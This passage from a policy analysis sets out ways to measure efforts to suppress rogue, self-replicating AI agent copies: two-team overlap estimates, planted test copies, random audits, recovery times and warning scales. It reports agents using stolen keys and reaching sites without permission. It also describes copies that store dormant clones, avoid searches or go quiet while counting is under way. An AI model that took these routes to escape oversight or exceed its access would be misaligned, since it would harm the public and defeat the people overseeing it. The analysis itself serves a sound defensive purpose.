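Counts of closed accounts, revoked keys and recovered machines are no better. Copies can each use several stolen accounts or share one, so the number of accounts closed has no fixed relationship to the number of copies. Keys to online services are easy to replace. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites*, reports that agents searched the web for exposed access keys and used them to query an FBI crime-statistics site. A count of recovered machines can include the same machine several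 times if surviving copies reinfect it. An agency might also announce that it has "taken down" a family of open-weight models, but removing a model from a download site doesn't delete the files people and agents already have, and a copy may be able to switch to another model.

Traces of activity are even harder to convert into a number of copies. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 30,000 scans on a web security service that may have come from AI agents between November 2025 and September 2026. Nolan describes more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki and tens of thousands of visits to one Vanderbilt University news page. One busy agent can load a page thousands of times, so these figures could come from a handful of agents or a large number. Researchers linked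 at least some of the activity to agents that OpenAI was running, so it is evidence about detection but not about a self-sustaining population.

### Estimating the copies that nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem with fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. Two teams searching for AI copies could do the same:

estimated population = (found by team A × found by team B) ÷ found by both

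Suppose team A finds 400 copies and team B finds 300, and 60 copies are on both lists. Team A found 60 of team B's 300, or 20 per cent. If it also found 20 per cent of the whole population, there are about 2,000 copies. Together the teams have found 640 different copies, so about 1,360 remain unfound. Allowing only for chance, the true total is probably between 1,600 and 2,400.

The teams have to search at the same time, without sharing leads and before anyone shuts a copy down. If team A removed its 400 first, team B could find none of them and the formula would give no estimate. The teams also need to recognise when they have found the same copy. If 20 of the 60 shared copies moved to new machines after one team found them and looked like different copies to the other, the overlap would be 40 and the estimate would rise to 3,000. Leaving known copies running for even a few hours is risky,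 so the searches would have to be short.

Planting test copies measures the detection rate directly. An outside body sets up 100 harmless copies that produce the same network traffic as real ones but cannot spread, and doesn't tell the searchers where they are. If the searchers find 30 of these and 600 real copies, their detection rate is about 30 per cent, which implies a real population of about 2,000. With only 100 test copies, the detection rate could plausibly be between 22 and 40 per cent, so the population could be between about 1,500 and 2,700.

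Test copies are likely to resemble the rogue copies that their designers already know about. If other rogue copies hide better, the test overstates the detection rate and the population estimate is too low. Webstresser's records showed a similar gap in the Cambridge researchers' decoys.

Random audits are the best check on methods that look only in the expected places. Inspectors pick machines at random and examine each one. If they inspect 3,000 and find nothing, they might be tempted to announce that there is nothing to find. A standard rule of thumb gives the highest share of infected machines that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence:

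highest plausible share = 3 ÷ (machines inspected × chance that an inspection spots a copy)

If inspectors examine 3,000 randomly chosen machines and find no copies of the AI, the 95 per cent upper limit on the share of machines infected is about 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 per cent, assuming inspections never miss a copy. In a population of a billion machines, that is a million infected machines. If inspections detect only 30 per cent of the copies on the machines examined, the limit rises to 3.3 million. To rule out more than 1,000 infected machines in a billion, inspectors would need to examine three million machines and find no copies, or ten million if they detect only 30 per cent.

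Inspectors could narrow the search if copies could run only on certain machines. If 10 million computers had suitable chips, the same 3,000 clean inspections would put the upper bound on infected machines at 10,000. But Anthropic's experiment with television boxes suggests that the set of suitable machines is growing, and an audit restricted to expensive computers would miss the newly suitable ones.

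### How polio officials certify that a virus has gone

Public health officials already have standards for deciding that a disease is absent. The World Health Organization (WHO) certifies a region as free of wild poliovirus only after at least three years in which no country there has detected the virus and surveillance has met WHO standards.

Most people who catch polio never become seriously ill, and only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis. Health workers therefore look for any child under 15 whose limbs suddenly go limp. Other illnesses, such as Guillain–Barré syndrome, cause the same kind of paralysis everywhere, so to meet the surveillance standard a country has to find at least one non-polio case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, or two where the risk of polio is higher. It also has to collect two usable stool samples within 14 days of the onset of paralysis from at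 least 80 per cent of the reported children.

When a country with 10 million children reports no polio, the number of cases of paralysis it found from other causes shows whether its doctors would have noticed polio. If they found 120, they probably would have, but if they found only five, they weren't looking.

Even this system can miss the virus. In September 2015 WHO removed Nigeria from its list of polio-endemic countries, after more than a year without a case. In August 2016 Nigeria reported new cases in Borno, a north-eastern state where the Boko Haram insurgency had kept health workers out of many villages. Scientists compared the new samples with old ones and found that the closest known relative was a strain last seen in 2011. Because poliovirus mutates at a fairly steady rate, they could tell that it had been spreading undetected for about five years. Africa received its certificate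 in 2020.

Nobody has published an equivalent standard for AI, so the one suggested here is inferred from the polio rules. Criminals already hijack other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials to run AI models, and Crawley and Tanaka cite both as precedents for what rogue agents might do. These ordinary hijackings could serve the same purpose as non-polio paralysis. A search of a country's data centres that is good enough to find rogue copies should also find some illicit mining, so a search that finds neither is not evidence that rogue copies are absent. Researchers would first have to measure how common ordinary hijackings are to set the minimum number a search should find in each country and on each type of machine. National averages would not be enough, as Borno showed.

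The genetic comparison may have an equivalent for AI too. In Anthropic's tests, copies passed notes to later copies, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built could rewrite its own code. Comparing a new find with earlier ones would reveal missed copies only if rogue copies changed in ways like these. If a copy's notes recorded 40 generations, and investigators had seen nothing like it since the fifth, they would know they had missed a long chain of copies.

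### Shared blind spots

If two searches tend to miss the same copies, a population estimate based on their overlap will be too low. Suppose 1,000 copies run on rented cloud servers and 4,000 on devices in people's homes. Team A finds 36 per cent of the cloud copies and 1 per cent of the home copies, 400 in all. Team B finds 26 per cent and 1 per cent, 300 in all. About 94 copies are on both lists. Multiplying the two totals and dividing by the overlap gives an estimate of about 1,280 copies, when there are actually 5,000.

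*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this blind spot is likely. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and open-source intelligence, which works from publicly available information, and listed 12 kinds of trace that an AI system outside human control might leave. The most reliable detection point they identified was network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models. An agent using those models has to contact the companies at every step. An agent running an open-weight model on hijacked machines does not, and they found that fewer traces are visible from outside as systems move from the cloud to local machines.

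Two teams that both relied on cloud traffic would miss the same AIs, even if their staff were independent. At least one search has to use a different source of evidence, such as random inspections of home devices or records from the companies that make them. Bollinger and colleagues rated directly searching for replication across infrastructure as hard to do from public sources but highly feasible for a regulator with access to providers' data.

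### Dormant copies

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that an AI system under containment might install dormant clones on many devices and restart once people relax the restrictions. Containment here means cutting off the data centres, networks or power the system depends on. He therefore treats removing the threat as a separate step that must come before relaxing containment.

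An accurate count of active copies would leave out stored ones, so the count could reach zero and the population could still come back. Three years without detecting poliovirus is strong evidence that it is gone, because an infection normally ends within weeks. A stored copy of an AI has no natural lifespan, so investigators could certify that no copies were running, but no period of inactivity would be long enough to certify that none were stored.

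Investigators could still estimate how many stored copies were waiting from how often copies restarted. Suppose 500 stored copies each have a 1 per cent chance of restarting in any month. Investigators who found every restart would see about five a month, and about 440 copies would still be stored after a year. A low, steady rate of restarts, with no sign that the restarted copies were in contact, would therefore suggest a large reserve. The method fails if the stored copies are waiting for a signal, such as the end of a network shutdown, because they would then all restart together. Authorities could lift the restrictions in one region first and watch for several months before lifting them elsewhere.

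### Copies that learn to avoid the search

Removal changes the mix of copies that remain. Suppose 8,000 copies are easy to find and 2,000 are hard to find, and each copy produces an average of 0.20 new copies a week. Each week the campaign removes 50 per cent of the easy-to-find copies and 5 per cent of the hard-to-find ones.

| Week | Easy to find | Hard to find | Total | Removed that week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
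| 1 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 4,100 |
| 6 | 1,345 | 4,023 | 5,367 | 873 |
| 11 | 226 | 8,091 | 8,317 | 518 |

In the table, the population falls by almost half and then recovers, while weekly takedowns fall until the tenth week and then barely rise. Takedowns can fall because a campaign with a steady detection rate is succeeding, or because it is failing and the remaining copies are the ones it can't detect. Here the share of the population removed each week drops from 41 per cent in the first week to 6 per cent in the eleventh. This drop doesn't require any individual copy to learn anything, though it would happen faster if copies shared information about how others had been caught.

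Test copies would reveal the change only if their designers kept improving them. One team could build harmless copies that escape the current search, and the campaign could report its detection rate for the new designs as well as the old. It could also reserve one search method for measurement and never shut down a copy because that method found it. Copies can't adapt to a search that never affects them, so that method's detection rate should fall more slowly than the others'. But some known copies would keep running, and a government would find that hard to defend if one of them did serious damage.

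### Net growth rate

Once investigators can estimate the population, the most direct measure of the campaign is how fast that estimate is changing. They divide the number of copies found by the detection rate, then repeat the estimate later using the same definitions. If a search finds 600 copies at a detection rate of 30 per cent, and a search a month later finds 600 at 40 per cent, the estimated population has fallen from 2,000 to 1,500, even though both searches found the same number of copies.

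The estimates are too rough to show weekly progress. The two-team example had a margin of error of about 20 per cent either way, so a population that shrinks by 5 per cent a week could easily appear to have grown from one week to the next. After ten weeks it would be 40 per cent smaller, and the estimates would probably show the decline.

This measure is most vulnerable to changes in definition. If an agency began counting a controlling agent's helpers as separate copies, the population would appear to jump. If it stopped counting copies on home devices, it would appear to have made rapid progress, as MACV did in 1967 when it dropped the village militia from its estimate of enemy strength.

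The case for judging a campaign by growth, recovery times, prices and harm together is an inference from earlier campaigns against traffickers, terrorists and botnets, and nobody has tried this combination on AI systems.

### Time to recover after a takedown

After a large takedown, investigators can time how long the population takes to return to its earlier size:

recovery time = ln(size before ÷ size after) ÷ ln(1 + weekly growth rate)

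A population cut in half that grows by 20 per cent a week recovers in just under four weeks. At 5 per cent a week, it takes about 14 weeks. If recovery took 4, 8 and then 14 weeks after successive takedowns of similar size, the campaign would be slowing the population's growth, even if the population recovered fully each time.

This measure doesn't require knowing the true size of the population. If a set of decoy servers attracts 2 per cent of all break-in attempts, the number it records will fall and recover in proportion to the total. Researchers timed the recovery of denial-of-service attacks in this way after the FBI's seizures in December 2022. The same approach could measure how long the population takes to replace a particular kind of copy, such as one that finds new security flaws for the rest, much as analysts could time how long a terrorist group takes to replace a commander.

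Decoys can show whether a population is recovering only if they keep attracting the same share of its activity. If survivors go quiet for two months or learn to recognise decoys, the population will appear to have been slow to recover. Analysts also need to watch other populations. If a different group of agents takes over the same vulnerable machines, the public will be no safer even if the original population never recovers.

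### Price of stolen computing access

AI copies need computing power, and criminals already sell access to hijacked servers and stolen accounts. If defenders made such access scarce, its price should rise. Undercover buyers could collect prices as the DEA does for cocaine, and would need a similar correction for quality:

price per working hour = price paid ÷ hours until the access stops working

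If a stolen account costs $20 and works for ten hours, an hour costs $2. If the same kind of account later works for only four hours, an hour costs $5, even though the advertised price is still $20. Buyers would also have to compare accounts that run models of similar ability and allow for changes in the legal price of computing. These dollar figures are invented because no suitable public price series exists.

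The price of access to hacked machines is the weakest of the measures early in an outbreak. Human criminals would account for most of the trade, so a small AI population would hardly affect the price. A large one might push it up by buying access, so a rise could mean either that defenders were winning or that copies were multiplying. Copies that broke into machines themselves would not appear in the market at all. A price rise is encouraging only if the estimated population is also falling.

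### Harm per month

The public will care most about what the copies do, such as stealing money, breaking into systems and disrupting hospitals. Voluntary reports are an unreliable measure of this. If a new law requires companies to report break-ins and the monthly total rises from 40 to 80, the law may explain the whole increase. A fixed panel of 1,000 organisations that let outside inspectors check their systems every month would give a fairer comparison.

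Harm can also be delayed or hidden. Anthropic overlooked one of its incidents for months, even though it held the transcripts. A population could also grow quietly and do little damage until it was large, so low measured harm is poor evidence that the population is small. Harm can also rise while the population shrinks. If a campaign reduces 10,000 copies that each cause $100 of damage a month to 1,000 that each cause $5,000, the population falls by 90 per cent but monthly damage rises from $1 million to $5 million.

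Analysts may also find it difficult to decide which attacks to count. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise in which current and former officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers. The players first faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and learned only in the second half that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Until then they argued about whether China, terrorists or an AI had done it, and they favored incompatible responses. A monthly harm figure would be uncertain for the same reason, so analysts would need to publish it as a range, with a low estimate that counts only confirmed cases and a high estimate that adds suspected ones.

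### Distance from the critical population size

If laboratories estimated the critical population size, as Crawley and Tanaka want, a campaign could compare it with the estimated size of the AI population. But in their example, small changes to the inputs greatly alter the critical size.

| Change to the example | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.05 instead of 0.035 | about 170 |
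| Collaboration gain of 0.025 instead of 0.035 | about 1,780 |
| Population needs 25% success to grow, not 20% | about 2,930 |
| 16 copies succeed 15% of the time, not 10% | about 90 |

The fourth row shows what would happen if defenders raised the rate at which copies are lost by a quarter. The critical size would rise, so a population of 2,000 would go from more than four times that size to about two-thirds of it. In this model, a modest improvement in takedowns can therefore turn growth into decline, and a count of takedowns would not show the change. The last row shows what might happen if the copies switched to a slightly better AI model. The population could stay at 300 copies and go from well below the critical size to well above it.

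The second and third rows are the problem, because they differ tenfold and nobody knows the collaboration gain for rogue copies. Crawley and Tanaka cite tests with as many as 1,024 agents on software tasks, in which success rose with the logarithm of the number of agents, but those agents were not trying to add others. Until someone runs the relevant tests, the critical size is better used as a guide to direction than as a figure to announce. A campaign that reported being "below the threshold" on present evidence would repeat the mistake of the crossover point by comparing one uncertain estimate with another.

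### Warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes an alert scale based on a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. The paper, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, names seven indicators, including deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition of resources, and defines alert levels from 0 to 5 by how widely these appear.

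| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use with consistent patterns |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment or measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised and corrective measures ineffective |

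The scale is a reasonable way to get policymakers' attention. Officials should hear when the number of known incidents goes from none to several, even before there is a precise estimate. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also decline to say which level applies now.

The scale has the detection problem when used to measure whether suppression is working, because "isolated", "multiple" and "widespread" describe how many incidents people have found. Better searching can raise the level with no change in the danger, and if nobody searched, it would stay at Level 0. Cable and colleagues traced agent activity on one website back to at least 6 March 2026, two months or more before the incidents then known, so anyone applying the scale in April would not have known about it. The level descriptions also contain no rule for moving down, such as a number of quiet months with a proven detection rate. It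 isn't clear how to classify Anthropic's incidents, which began in tests and reached real systems.

The exception is Level 5, which depends on whether corrective measures work. The scale would be more useful if the lower levels did too. Each level could also require a minimum detection rate. For example, a government might be able to declare Level 1 only if searchers had recently found at least half of a set of planted test copies. Without that evidence, the official level would be "unknown".

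### What RAND and others have proposed

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found that governments and developers had no common way to analyse such incidents and no clear thresholds for when one should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking, and open models were especially hard to monitor. The study recommends a shared definition, agreed criteria for detection, tracking of computing resources and possibly mandatory reporting.

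Agreed detection criteria and mandatory reporting would make the measures described above much easier to collect. Two search teams, for example, can't compare lists unless they agree on what they are looking for. Deciding that an incident is over would still require separate criteria. A mandatory reporting rule introduced during an outbreak would disrupt every trend that depended on reports, so governments would do better to introduce it beforehand.

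Players in RAND's exercise wanted a plan to identify compromised systems, track them and shut them down. They also concluded that the US government would depend on the owners of affected networks for information about what the AI was doing. Smith and colleagues list seven main capabilities that players asked for, including targeted shutdowns, ways to counterattack and a back channel to China. None of the seven would show whether a counterattack has reduced the number of agents. This gap matters more if the response is drastic, because a government that disconnects a region's networks also disconnects the sensors there, and the number of detected copies will drop whether or not the copies have stopped running.

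Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and argues that a response should still function when both are poor. This is plausible for containment, since cutting power to a data centre stops the copies inside it whether or not anyone has counted them. It is less plausible for the next step, because officials are supposed to relax containment only after they have neutralised the threat, and they can't know they have done so without some way to check. His most severe responses include shutting down power and production, which would kill people for as long as the shutdowns lasted, so being unable to tell when to stop could be worse than the original incident.

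Measuring suppression also requires someone to do the counting. A platform operator can monitor the agents that use its platform, but *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that open environments have no intermediary between participants. By default, there is no vantage point from which to monitor the agents and no operator to maintain the monitoring. The paper mentions methods that could work with partial information, such as pooling data that organisations volunteer, but describes them as early-stage.

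### "Takedown counts are all we will have at first"

In the first week of an outbreak, an official could fairly object that planted tests, audits and price series are less urgent than removing copies. The copies would be spreading, and defenders might only be able to stop the population while it is small. If there is a critical size, early removals matter more than later ones, and defenders should not delay them to improve the statistics.

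A campaign can reasonably begin by counting takedowns, and publish the figure as a count of takedowns. For each copy, it can also record when and how someone found it, when it was installed, which model it ran and which copy created it. Wiping the machine would destroy most of this information, so it is important to record it beforehand.

The share of newly found copies that can be traced to a copy already found gives an estimate of the detection rate almost immediately. Responders to Ebola outbreaks make a similar check when they count how many new patients were already on their lists of known contacts. Patients who were not on a list must have caught the disease through someone the responders had missed. If investigators find 40 new copies and can trace 30 of them to a copy they had already found, they are probably seeing about three-quarters of the population. If they can trace only four,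 they are probably seeing about a tenth. The estimate will be wrong if copies that have produced others are easier or harder to find than the rest, but it needs no planted tests and works with a few dozen cases.

A government could also prepare in advance, at little expense, by placing test copies on volunteers' networks this year and learning how many its agencies find. Bollinger and colleagues noted in June 2026 that nobody had tested their methods against a real incident, because none had been confirmed. Agent activity discovered over the following months has given such methods a partial trial, and outsiders working from public web pages did well. However, those agents had left messages on sites that anyone could read, and copies hiding from a campaign might not leave such evidence.

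### "Any new measure will be gamed as well"

Goodhart's law applies to estimated growth rates as much as to body counts. An agency under pressure could plant test copies that are easy to find, choose the search period that gives the best trend, or search home devices less. The copies could also distort the measures, such as by staying inactive when they knew investigators were counting.

The most useful protection is independent counting. In September 2026 independent researchers found at least 12 more websites that agents apparently built by OpenAI had reached without permission, according to Nolan. OpenAI had acknowledged that the agents targeted sites other than Hugging Face, but had published details only of that attack. The researchers had no stake in a low number but may have had some stake in a high one, as security companies did with botnets, so it helps to have two groups with different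 interests do the measuring. Bollinger and colleagues call for an international monitoring body that is independent of AI developers and doesn't rely on industry money. They also accept that nobody can use open sources to detect a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because companies hold the most revealing records. Without a legal right to those records, an independent body could report honestly but would miss much of the evidence.

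Using several measures makes manipulation harder, because faking a lower growth rate doesn't change the price of stolen access or the number of hospitals disrupted. But it also lets officials publicise whichever measure looks best. If five unrelated measures each have a 20 per cent chance of looking good by luck, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will.

The campaign should say beforehand what would count as failure. Before a major takedown, it could announce that the operation will have failed unless, three months later, the estimated population is below 8,000, searchers detect at least 30 per cent of test copies they have not seen before, and break-ins have not increased across the fixed panel. Somebody should also decide in advance what to do if the operation fails, whether that is a change of tactics or more drastic containment. *When should an AI incident trigger an international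 response* proposes a comparable sequence of eight criteria for escalation at the start of a crisis and tests them on real incidents. Similar trials could test criteria for failure, using simulated outbreaks in which the organisers know the true population and the players do not.

Writing criteria in advance is not enough if the campaign controls the data. The NATO mission in Afghanistan stopped producing the assessments its own target depended on. An outside body would have to control the test copies, the panel and the publication date, so that the figures are published even when they are bad.
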